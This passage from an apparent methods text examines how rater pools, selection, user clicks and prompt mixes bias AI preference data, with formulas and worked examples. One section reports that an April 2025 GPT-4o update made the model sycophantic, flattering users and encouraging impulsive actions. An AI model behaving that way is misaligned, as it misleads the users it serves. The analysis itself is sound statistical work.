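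### Raters in 2025 and 2026

In May 2026 the short course listed Scale AI, Surge AI, Labelbox, Prolific and Amazon among the main suppliers of raters. Developers increasingly want specialists because chatbots now do work that a casual reader can't check. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, directly or through vendors, even though these companies had the strongest models and could have used them as judges.

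HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, contains about 40,000 comparisons labeled by more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, science and coding tasks, and the translation company Translated supplied those for tasks in 13 languages other than English. The requirements were least strict for general raters. Science raters needed a relevant degree, coding raters needed work experience as software engineers, and multilingual raters had to be fluent in the language of their tasks.

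The published country shares differ greatly between the four kinds of task:

| Tasks | Countries with the most raters |
|---|---|
| General | US 57%, UK 17%, Canada 11% |
| Science | US 59%, UK 17%, Canada 10% |
| Coding | US 25%, India 20%, Egypt 15% |
| Multilingual | China 13%, South Korea 7%, Taiwan 6% |

The count of 77 countries is misleading for the general tasks, where three countries supplied 85% of the raters. India, with its very large number of English speakers, supplied 2.8%. Kenya and Nigeria appear only among the multilingual raters, at 0.6% each.

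Eckman and colleagues tell their students that wealthy countries commission this work and lower-income countries do it. That description fits InstructGPT, which they cite, and partly fits the coding tasks in HelpSteer3-Preference, where another tenth of the raters came from Bangladesh, Jordan and the Palestinian territories. It doesn't fit the general and science tasks at all. One company's dataset isn't enough to establish how common each pattern is, but it shows that a developer can't assume a single global workforce produced all of its labels.

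Entry requirements deliberately narrow the pool. They suit questions of fact, but under the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, raters also consider clarity and give an overall preference. A physicist has no special authority on how long or how friendly an explanation should be, and may like more technical detail than most users do. The label records one overall choice, so the developer can't easily separate the rater's expertise from their taste.

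The choice of vendor may also matter. Raters from Scale AI more often expressed strong preferences, while raters from Translated more often called one answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained raters differently and that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers.

Pay affects who joins a pool, and public information about it is poor. In the 2022 red-teaming project, MTurk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations and could finish at least two sets of five an hour, for at least $15 to $19 an hour. Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour. Wang and colleagues give no amounts for 2025, but report that Scale AI sets pay by skill, project and local cost of living, and that active raters at Translated earn at least their local minimum wage. Nobody outside the companies appears to have checked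 these stated policies against what raters on this project earned. Eckman and colleagues say that many crowdworkers earn less than the minimum wage and lack health insurance and job security.

An hourly wage of $15 is close to the legal minimum in California but a good professional income in Manila, so the same wage attracts different people in different places. It appeals most to people with spare time and few better offers. According to studies summarised in the short course, crowdworkers are younger and more educated than the general population but have lower incomes, and they spend more time at home and alone.

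### People who do not belong in the pool

Pools also contain outsiders. Someone in a country that a platform doesn't accept can rent an account from someone in a country that it does. Someone without a degree can claim to have one, and a program can fill in answers with no person behind it. The resulting bias follows the same logic as before:

bias from outsiders = share of outsiders × (mean of outsiders − mean of genuine members)

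Suppose 60% of genuine raters prefer answer A, and 16% of the labels come from scripts that click at random. The recorded preference for A falls to 58.4%, because random clicks pull every result towards 50%. If those labels came from AI agents that choose A 90% of the time, it would rise to 64.8%. Agents with consistent preferences can therefore distort the results more than random scripts, and the direction of the distortion is harder to predict.

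Even if the person using a rented account judges answers carefully and belongs to the target population, the dataset records the account owner's country, which distorts any comparison between countries or weighting by country. Profiles can also be wrong for innocent reasons. Some PRISM participants were born or lived in countries for which Kirk and colleagues had set up no study, and one explanation they give is that the participants' Prolific profiles were outdated or incorrect.

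False claims are most harmful when a developer looks for a small group. If 2% of a platform's 10,000 members are nurses, and 3% of the others would say they are nurses to get a better-paid task, the platform has 200 real nurses and 294 impostors, so about 60% of its "nurses" are impostors. Higher pay for specialists gives people more reason to lie, and so gives developers more reason to ask for proof.

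Gordon and colleagues (2026) report the largest test so far for AI agents among online survey respondents in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They collected 5,200 survey responses from 10 platforms and used an automated check for AI agents, which flagged 11–16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform.

The flagged responses looked more like those of old-fashioned scripts than of modern chatbots. Gordon explains in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that the team ran three chatbots through the same survey. The chatbots did better than humans on nearly all quality measures, whereas the flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the quality of human answers is a bigger problem than AI agents. Platforms that recruit their own members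 did better than those that buy in participants from many sources, and this difference was several times larger than the effect of AI agents.

Prolific, which paid for the study, built the detection tool and employs Gordon, benefits from a ranking that favours platforms with their own members. Sean Westwood, a political scientist whose 2025 study showed that AI agents could complete surveys undetected, told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific has not let them use the tool. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. But the 125 came from only five AI systems, so the trial can't show how well the tool would catch an agent built to evade it. The participants also had high approval ratings, and less trusted accounts may be worse. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California,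 Davis, who was not involved, nevertheless called the study rigorous and said her own work also points to human fraud as the larger problem.

A second research team found much higher rates. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, 6% to 41% of participants failed tests for AI, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% also failed. If the tests catch every agent and misjudge people online as often as in person, the true rates would be about 4% to 40%. The low end is fairly close to the 1% or less that Gordon and colleagues found on most platforms, but 40% is more than double their figure for MTurk.

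Bots are difficult to detect. One team suspected bots in a dataset collected through Prolific because of odd patterns in response times. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the team accepts a critic's demonstration that such patterns cannot establish that bots were present, but still considers online studies vulnerable.

All of this evidence comes from surveys and experiments, so labelling projects may be better or worse protected. MTurk supplied about 80% of Anthropic's 2022 data, but Anthropic collected it before chatbots were widely available, and a developer recruiting there today would face a different risk. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues banned raters from using language models, and both vendors took steps to enforce the ban. Even genuine raters had reason to break it, because the project required a written justification for every choice and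 a chatbot can write one in seconds. According to the review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, reported use of language models approaches one third in crowd work that involves a lot of text. Genuine raters who use chatbots belong in the pool, but some of their labels may reflect the chatbot's preferences.

### What developers disclose about raters

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) runs a Transparency Initiative that sets a standard for describing where polling data comes from. Its members promise to publish details of their polls, including the population a poll describes, the list or panel it drew on and whom that leaves out, the company that supplied the respondents, how the pollster recruited them and what it offered them, the number of respondents, the dates, the exact questions and any weighting. AAPOR doesn't certify that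 a member's methods are good, but it asks for enough information to let readers judge for themselves.

AI developers have no such standard, and the leading ones have come to publish less over time. Chalkidis read the public documents for six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. Nearly all the useful detail about raters was in the early papers. The contrast is clear for some of the items that a pollster would have to report:

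| | InstructGPT (2022) | HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Claude 4 (2025) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of raters | Upwork and Scale AI | Scale AI and Translated | "Several data work platforms" | Not given |
| Number of raters | About 40 | More than 6,400 | Not given | Not given |
| Entry requirements | Described in detail | Described for each kind of task | Not given | Not given |
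| Where raters come from | Nationalities of about half | Share for each country | Not given | Not given |

The other companies were no more open. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 model in 2023 without saying how many people made them or who they were. Google wrote that it considers gender, age and ethnic diversity "for certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", which may or may not include preference labeling. Alibaba's reports on its Qwen models describe the ranking task but not how the company hired or chose the raters.

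One possible reason is that human labels now make up a smaller part of training. Meta's report on Llama 3 says most of its training data came from models. But Anthropic's statement for Claude 4 confirms that people still select preferred answers, so who they are still matters. Chalkidis suspects the silence also hides the labour behind the models. Another likely reason is competition, because good preference data is expensive and a rival could learn from how a company collects it. NVIDIA makes most of its money from chips and released its dataset for anyone to use, so it had less to protect.

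Without these facts, nobody outside the company can estimate coverage error, because the formula requires knowing whom the pool leaves out. The GPT-5 documents don't show whether the raters lived in one country or many. Even the better-documented projects would struggle with the first item on AAPOR's list, which requires a pollster to name one population. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, discussed several without choosing one.

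Eckman and colleagues call on machine-learning researchers to publish their labelling instructions, screenshots of the task and the rules for selecting raters. They also list demographics, but with a question mark. Their hesitation is understandable for small teams, because colleagues could easily identify people such as the one Albanian and the one Zimbabwean in the InstructGPT survey. The risk is much smaller with thousands of raters, and a developer could publish each country's share, as NVIDIA did, without identifying anyone.

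## Who in the pool ends up supplying the labels

Only some members of a rater pool see a task, accept it, pass its entry test and keep working. Selection error arises when these people judge differently from the rest of the pool. If nurses have distinctive preferences, for example, a nurse who has joined Prolific but scrolls past the task contributes to selection error. A nurse who has never joined contributes instead to coverage error, which concerns people who could never have received the task.

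Developers can usually do more about selection error than about who is missing from the pool, because they already have a way to contact everyone in it. They can raise the pay, send reminders or reserve places for people who rarely volunteer, but these measures don't reach people outside the pool.

### A formula for selection error

The size of the bias depends on how closely taking part goes together with judging a certain way:

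bias = covariance of participation and judgment ÷ mean participation rate

The covariance is the average of participation times judgment, minus the product of their averages. It is positive if people who prefer answer A take part more often, and zero if taking part is unrelated to preferring A.

Suppose a pool has two groups of equal size. In the first, 30% take part and 70% prefer A. In the second, 10% take part and 50% prefer A. Across the whole pool, 20% take part and 60% prefer A. The average product of participation and support for A is (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.50)/2 = 0.13, and the product of their averages is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. The covariance is therefore 0.01 and the bias is 0.01/0.20 = 0.05, so 65% of the labels favor A. A reward model trained on them would score A 0.62 above B instead of 0.41.

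The first group makes up half the pool but three quarters of the raters, and this imbalance causes all of the error. The calculation assumes that within each group, people who take part have the same preferences as people who don't. If they differ, the bias could be larger or smaller.

Low participation does no harm by itself, since rates of 3% and 1% would also give 65%. Higher participation does not always help, either. In a pool of 10,000, the original rates produce 2,000 raters. If a bonus raises the first group's rate to 50% and leaves the second group's at 10%, there are 3,000 raters but the figure is less accurate, at 67%. If both original rates rise by 20 points instead, there are 4,000 raters and the figure is 62.5%.

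### Traits that affect both participation and judgment

Eckman and colleagues explain selection error with a diagram adapted from survey research. Arrows lead from a rater's characteristics to how likely the person is to take part and how likely they are to give a certain label. The labels are biased only if the same characteristic affects both, or if one characteristic affects participation and a related one affects the label.

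Impatience might affect both who takes labelling work and which answers they prefer. Pay per task rewards speed, so it may attract people who read quickly and dislike long answers, and the labels would then favour short ones. This is a guess. To test it, a developer would need labels from pool members who normally turn the work down.

The diagram suggests several remedies. A developer can weaken the first arrow by recruiting people with different motives, as survey organisations do with random samples, reminders and appeals to public service. Eckman and colleagues are unsure this will work for labelling, because many people have no interest in doing it.

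A developer can also weaken the link between raters' backgrounds and their labels by training all raters to apply the same standard. Who takes part then matters less, but the labels reflect the guidelines rather than the raters' own preferences. The remaining option is weighting, which loses some precision and works only if the developer has recorded the rater characteristics that matter.

### Entry tests and minority judgments

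Developers also select raters deliberately. For InstructGPT, OpenAI looked for applicants who agreed with its researchers roughly 75% of the time, both in flagging sensitive text and in ranking answers. Applicants also wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers scored those answers out of 7. They treated the cutoffs as flexible and made the final choices subjectively.

A test of agreement removes careless applicants, but it also removes careful ones with unusual tastes. Imagine a test of 20 comparisons with a pass mark of 15. Most applicants share the researchers' tastes and agree with them 80% of the time. A fifth of applicants have different tastes and agree 65% of the time. Someone who guesses agrees 50% of the time. The chances of passing are then:

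| Applicant | Agreement with researchers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the researchers' tastes | 80% | 80% |
| Has different tastes | 65% | 25% |
| Guesses | 50% | 2% |

The test screens out guessers very well, but applicants with minority tastes fall from 20% of careful applicants to only 7% of those who pass. If 20% of this minority prefer answer A, compared with 70% of the majority, support for A among careful applicants rises from 60% before the test to 66% after it.

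A longer test would make this worse. With 200 comparisons and the same 75% pass mark, about 97% of the majority and fewer than 1% of the minority would pass. The longer test would measure each applicant's agreement more accurately, so fewer people with different tastes would pass by luck.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the raters are for. In Coyne's terms, an agreement test suits raters who extend the designers' judgments. For raters who represent a population, Coyne suggests that a developer may need to weight by group when a minority's preferences are very different. An agreement test leaves fewer minority raters to weight, so the developer in the example would have to count each one almost three times. In practice, the minority members who pass are also likely to be those whose tastes are closest to the researchers'.

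OpenAI also hired a second set of raters from the same vendors without a screening test, and used none of their labels for training. These raters agreed with each other 77% of the time, and the screened raters 73%. It is slightly reassuring that screening did not produce an unusually uniform group by this measure, but the two groups may have judged different answers, and a small group could consistently dissent even if average agreement is high. OpenAI would have needed labels from the applicants who failed the test to find out which judgments it removed.

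For their 2022 assistant, Anthropic's researchers chose raters based on their writing rather than filtering on agreement. They checked their most prolific workers, about 20 people who had supplied around 80% of the data, and banned a few people for very poor work.

A rater with unusual preferences could pass this check by writing well. The check is therefore less likely than an agreement test to exclude minority judgments, as long as writing ability is unrelated to preferences. The two may be related, since people with more education or more practice in written English may also prefer a different style of answer.

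Anthropic also dropped comparisons in which the rater chose the weakest preference on the scale. Removing these labels can have a similar effect to removing raters. If 60 raters slightly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B, the 40 votes for B may be the only ones left.

### When a few people supply most of the labels

Two labels from the same rater give less information about raters in general than two labels from different people. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average:

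design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective number of labels = number of labels ÷ design effect

Here m is the number of labels per rater and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same rater. If ρ is 0, a rater's m labels are as informative as labels from m different people. If ρ is 1, each rater always repeats the same choice, so each person counts as one label however many they supply.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) lists 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters for the preference data that Anthropic released from its 2022 project. That is about 1,473 each if the raters shared the work equally. Suppose ρ, the correlation between labels from the same rater, is 0.05. For a choice that is evenly split overall, such as between a longer and a shorter answer, the rates at which individual raters choose the longer one would then have a standard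 deviation of about 11 percentage points. The design effect would be about 75, so for estimating an average over raters, the dataset would be as informative as about 2,300 independent labels. The standard error of that average would be about 1 percentage point, compared with 0.1 points for 169,352 independent labels.

The result depends heavily on ρ. The effective number would be about 10,800 if ρ were 0.01 and about 570 if it were 0.2. Outsiders can't calculate the true value because the released data doesn't record which rater gave each label.

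As the number of labels per person grows, the effective number of labels approaches the number of raters divided by ρ, which is 115/0.05 = 2,300. Doubling the labels from the same raters would add only about 15 to the effective number, while collecting the original number of labels from twice as many raters would raise it to about 4,500.

The same calculation favours datasets that spread the work more widely. Zhang and colleagues give figures for PRISM and for Community Alignment, a dataset they collected at Meta from raters in five countries:

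| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Average per rater | Effective number if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 169,352 | 115 | 1,473 | 2,300 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 18 | 14,600 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 65 | 55,700 |

PRISM has less than a sixth as many comparisons as the Anthropic data but about six times the effective number of raters. The median rater supplied 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. Both medians are close to the averages, so no small group of raters appears to dominate either dataset.

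The figure of 115 raters for Anthropic is doubtful, and the true number may be higher. A demographic table from the 2022 project lists 115 general workers and another 28 selected ones. The figure also matches the 115 people, out of 324, who answered the red-teaming project's survey.

A larger pool of raters would make little difference if a few people supplied most of the labels. When Anthropic's researchers checked their most prolific workers, they found that 20 raters had supplied 80% of the comparisons. With that split and ρ still at 0.05, the effective number falls to about 615 with 115 raters in total, and about 620 with 324.

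Concentration can also cause bias, which the design effect doesn't measure. If the 20 busiest raters prefer longer answers 70% of the time and the other 95 do so 50% of the time, the average rater prefers them 53% of the time, but 66% of the labels favor them. The formula for selection error covers this case if participation means the number of labels a person supplies. A limit on labels per person would reduce both the bias and the design effect.

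The effective number of 2,300 applies to averages over raters, such as how much people like long answers. Where nearly everyone would make the same choice, as between correct and incorrect code, a rater's labels on different prompts are close to independent, and almost all of them add information. The figure therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic could have trained an equally good model on 2,300 labels.

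### Users who click

Developers can also collect judgments from their own users, for example through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This can greatly reduce coverage error when current users are the target population, because nearly all of them can use the buttons. But the sample then depends almost entirely on which users choose to click.

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) gives a formula for the resulting error in an average:

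error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that responds, σ is the standard deviation of the judgments, and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between responding and holding a certain view. This ρ is different from the correlation in the design effect. Meng's formula is equivalent to the earlier one. Since each person either responds or doesn't, the covariance equals ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing it by the participation rate f gives Meng's version.

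Suppose 100,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users rate a new style of answer, and half of all users like it. The fraction who rate it, f, is 0.001, and the standard deviation of liking it (scored 1 or 0), σ, is 0.5. If the correlation between rating the style and liking it, ρ, is 0.005, then the error in the estimated share who like it is ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ = 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.5, or about 8 percentage points. A random sample of 40 users has a typical error of the same size.

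A correlation of 0.005 is fairly large for an action as rare as clicking. In this example, 1.16 in every thousand users who like the new style click, compared with 0.84 in every thousand who don't, so satisfied users are about 38% more likely to click. Even if only satisfied users clicked, the correlation would be just 0.032.

The value 0.005 comes from Meng, who estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large 2016 election survey and supporting Donald Trump, whose voters were slightly less likely to report their choice. With a correlation that size, answers from 2.3 million people (1% of eligible voters) would be about as accurate as those from a random sample of 400. The correlation for chatbot clicks could be larger or smaller.

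More clicks help only if ρ stays the same. With a million clicks and ρ still at 0.005, the error in the example falls to 2.5 points. But if satisfied users remain 38% more likely to click, ρ rises to about 0.016 and the error is still 8 points. A company can't tell from the clicks which of these has happened, because everyone in the data clicked. To find out, it would need to ask a random sample of users and follow up until most of them had replied.

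*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared large surveys with official counts, a check that is rarely possible. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points in May 2021. In estimating this share, it was at times no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people. An Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by random sampling of addresses, was off by 4 points.

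The Facebook survey also missed people who don't use Facebook, so selection was only part of the problem. Bradley and colleagues' calculation combines errors of coverage, selection and response. They found that the survey included too few people without a college degree, a group with lower vaccination rates, and did not weight by education. They say this explains only part of the gap.

The survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so comparing one wave with another did not cancel out the bias. A company could have the same problem when it compares two versions of a chatbot by counting clicks. If a flattering answer makes pleased users more likely to press the button, the flattering version will look better than it would in a survey of everyone who tried it.

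### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's fuller account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes made at once, including adjustments to memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

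Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests generally looked good too. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI trained the model partly on clicks, favourable reactions from users helped persuade the company to launch it, and the model then behaved in a way the company considered unacceptable. These facts don't establish that the clicks caused the problem. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. It published no experiment that removed the clicks and kept the other changes.

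The episode is even weaker evidence of selection error, because neither account compares users who click with users who don't. People who enjoy flattery may click more often, which would be selection error. Or most users may like a flattering answer when they read it and regret relying on it later, which would be a measurement problem. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter account published a few days earlier, points towards the second explanation. It attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

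The two explanations call for different remedies. A random sample of users would correct for who clicks, but if most people like flattery at first, a representative sample would like it too. OpenAI would have to ask the same people again later to see whether they still liked it. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI also proposed an optional early testing phase for users interested in giving direct feedback. These volunteers may be good at spotting problems, and the company needs only a few people to notice a serious one. But they are likely to be more enthusiastic than most of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week, so their average opinion would be a poor guide to everyone's.

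### Voters on public comparison sites

On sites such as Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Unlike a company studying its own users, the people who run such a site have no list of the population they want to describe. Anyone who finds the site can vote, and keen visitors can vote many times.

Outsiders know little about who the voters are. Voters are probably more interested in AI than most chatbot users, since they choose to spend their free time comparing models, but that is an inference from the design of the sites. Without some information about the voters, outsiders can't use Meng's formula to estimate the error. A site could learn more by asking a random fraction of its visitors about their background and how often they vote, then checking whether frequent voters prefer different answers from people who vote once.

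## Which prompts and answers the raters see

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts and vote on the answers, so who visits the site affects both the prompts and the votes. Other projects take their prompts from customers, paid raters or old chat logs. A developer could recruit a perfectly representative sample of its users and still draw the wrong conclusions about what they prefer if it asked them about the wrong tasks or showed them no answer they wanted.

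### Where prompts come from

For InstructGPT, OpenAI mostly used prompts that customers had sent to its earlier models, nearly all in English. By June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly used another language, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own prompts in 2022. People paid to think of something to ask may not ask what they would at home, and some of these workers were trying to provoke harmful answers. The resulting dataset, HH-RLHF, is easy to tell apart from other collections. For *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a classifier to guess which of seven collections an English conversation came from. They hid the chatbot's replies and removed giveaways such as the tags that replace people's names. The classifier was right 53% of the time, compared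 with 14% for random guessing, and it recognised 86% of the HH-RLHF conversations.

Public chat logs contain questions that people asked for their own reasons, but the people are not typical. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT models, and they did not need an account. The chatbots ran on Hugging Face, a website for people who build AI models. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that these users may be more technical than most, may live in countries where ChatGPT is banned, or may have come to test the limits on explicit content.

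*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among the least active users of each, programming made up 14.5% of conversations on WildChat and 5.1% on Copilot, creative writing made up 21.6% on WildChat and 3.5% on Copilot, and travel made up 0.6% on WildChat and 3.2% on Copilot. Overall, WildChat's mix of topics was closer to that of Copilot's heaviest users than to that of its lightest.

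The prompts differ between voting sites. In *The PRISM Alignment Project* (2024), an early version of their PRISM paper, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues describe Chatbot Arena's topics as dominated by coding, software and other practical tasks. *compar:IA* (2026) reports, from an analysis of more than 175,000 conversations, that people on the French government's voting site mostly want to learn something, get advice, produce a text or look something up. The paper warns that selection bias may affect these prompts.

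For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues steered the topics by asking each participant for two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected the participant's values, and two about something controversial in the participant's community. This mix represents daily use poorly, but it produces more of the disagreements the researchers wanted to study.

The sources also differ in how often users are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that when users make a claim in a prompt, it is valid more often in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena. If users are nearly always right, raters have few chances to show whether they want a chatbot to correct mistaken users or agree with them.

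### Measured use in 2025 and 2026

A developer needs to know what people ordinarily ask to judge whether a set of prompts is skewed. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans up to July 2025. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing accounted for nearly 80% of them. Computer programming made up only 4.2% of messages. Messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of all messages.

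OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the same three uses still led in 2026, although images and other media had risen to 7.8% of messages. These figures leave out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, acknowledges that the data probably understates technical use as a result.

Coding was the top use of Claude in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) instead classifies what Claude produced in chats and in Cowork, a tool for longer tasks. Explanations were the most common product, at 17%, followed by documents at 15% and guidance at 11%, while code and technical work together made up about a sixth. The two reports use different categories, so the figures don't show that coding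 fell. Both coding shares are well above the figure for ChatGPT.

Even one product has no single "real" mix of prompts. The share of Claude conversations that were personal rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more about health and emotional problems. A developer who sampled prompts only on weekdays would get too few personal conversations. The mix also depends on whether the developer counts messages or people. If one programmer sends 100 messages about coding and nine other people each ask for advice once, 92% of the messages are about coding, but only 10% of the people asked about it.

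Few researchers have compared a public log with company figures using the same categories. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, did so for 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia:

| | Australian WildChat conversations | OpenAI's global figures |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 61% | 37% |
| Asking the chatbot to produce something | 75% | 40% |
| Practical guidance | 15% | 29% |
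| Self-expression | 17% | 8% |

Ma and colleagues suggest that Australians may use ChatGPT in a distinctive way, though they treat the comparison as descriptive only. Some of the gap probably comes from WildChat itself. When they labelled samples from four other countries in the same log, the work-related share was always above OpenAI's global figure, ranging from 41% in the UK to 84% in China. In the Australian log, self-expression stayed mostly below 10% until late 2024 but reached 60% in June 2025, so developers would get very different datasets depending on which months they drew prompts from.

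Prompts collected a few years ago also miss newer kinds of work. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions increasingly consist of Claude carrying out long, multi-step tasks. A rater who compares two replies to one message sees little of such work.

### What the mix of prompts changes

Suppose model X beats model Y on 60% of coding prompts and 45% of advice prompts. X's overall win rate depends on how many of the prompts are about coding:

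X's win rate = coding share × 60% + advice share × 45%

| Share of coding prompts | X's overall win rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 57% |
| 35%, the February figure for Claude | 50% |
| 20% | 48% |
| 4%, the 2025 figure for ChatGPT | 46% |

The two models tie when exactly a third of the prompts are about coding. A site with a larger share of coding prompts would rank X first and a site with a smaller share would rank Y first, even if the same people voted on both and judged every answer the same way, and collecting more votes would not resolve the disagreement.

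This problem affects a reward model less than a ranking, because a reward model takes the prompt into account. With enough examples of each kind, it can learn that people prefer X's style for code and Y's style for advice. The mix of prompts then mainly affects how well it learns each preference. A set of 10,000 prompts would include 60 travel questions at WildChat's rate and 320 at Copilot's. If people were evenly split on a choice, the standard error would be 6.5 percentage points with 60 labels and 2.8 with 320. If the data includes no travel questions, the reward model's scores for travel answers have to be extrapolated from people's preferences on other prompts.

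A developer may therefore have good reason to include rare or difficult prompts more often than users send them. But it misleads readers if it reports an average over that set as a measure of ordinary use.

### Who raises which topics

When raters write their own prompts, the choice of raters also affects the topics. Kirk and colleagues measured this in their first PRISM case study. They used a language model to turn each of the 8,011 opening prompts into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped prompts with similar numbers into 22 topics, which covered 70% of the prompts. They estimated how the chance of raising each topic varied with a rater's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion, after allowing for the type of conversation.

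Of the 638 coefficients for these characteristics, 73, or 11%, were significant at the 1% level. If identity made no difference, about six would be. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and non-binary people wrote about three times as many of those prompts as their share of the sample would suggest. People over 55 asked more about elections and travel than those under 25. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from almost every other region did.

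The 11% is the share of relationships that were detectable, not a measure of their strength. Some are also hard to interpret. For example, people born in the Middle East asked more about the Israel-Palestine conflict, but 94% of them were from Israel and 57% were Jewish, so the data can't separate the effect of region from that of religion.

The instructions had a broader effect on topics than participants' identity did. All of the 22 topics except climate change were significantly linked to the type of conversation. People from different backgrounds also often asked nearly the same thing. Kirk and colleagues looked for small clusters of very similar prompts, and in 84% of them the participants were at least as diverse as a random group. For example, fourteen prompts asked whether God exists, half from religious participants and half from people with no religion.

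### How rankings shift

In the second case study, Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models in PRISM using 6,669 opening prompts from 1,246 participants who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation. Up to four randomly chosen models answered each prompt, and the participant scored the answers. To combine the scores, they imagined a champion model that faces one random challenger after another. Each challenger replaces the champion at the rate it beat that model in the data. A model's final score is the share of time it would spend as champion.

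The ranking of models also changed with the subset of data used. Across 1,000 random samples of 100 participants each, the results varied so much that the top ten models were hard to separate. Many early preference studies had only about 100 raters. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. With only American participants, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places. A small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model gained seven among those in Africa.

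Some of the seven-place shifts in the regional rankings may be noise. Kirk and colleagues included any region with at least 20 participants and did not estimate how far each regional ranking would move by chance. Even random groups of 100 produced unstable rankings.

Kirk and colleagues also compared PRISM with Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and zephyr-7b did significantly better. One likely reason is the difference in subject matter. Refusing to answer lowered a model's score in PRISM by about 9 points out of 100, and a cautious model will refuse more often when people ask about abortion than when they ask for code. But the participants differed too, since PRISM included people who rarely or never used chatbots. The researchers could not separate the two explanations, which would require showing each group of participants the other group's prompts.

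### When raters write their own prompts

The same difficulty affects comparisons between groups within one dataset. Suppose everyone comparing models X and Y has identical tastes, but students write 80% coding prompts and 20% advice prompts, while retired people do the reverse. X will win 57% of the students' comparisons and 48% of the retired people's. An analyst could easily conclude that the groups prefer different models, although their members would agree on any pair of answers. Different prompts can also hide a real disagreement if each group happens to ask about subjects on which its favourite model is weak.

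Comparing the groups within each topic helps. Kirk and colleagues held both the model and the topic fixed and found that men and women still rated some models differently. But topics are broad, and two groups that both ask about "health" may be asking quite different questions. Suh and Chang matched pairs of chat collections on topic, task, type of follow-up and length, and their classifier still told them apart 75% to 83% of the time, only 3 to 6 points less than before matching.

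A rater's earlier choices also affect which answers they see in longer conversations. In PRISM, the model that a participant scored highest on the first prompt wrote both answers to every later prompt. About 70% of PRISM's comparisons come from these later turns, so they depend on the participant's earlier choices as well as their prompts.

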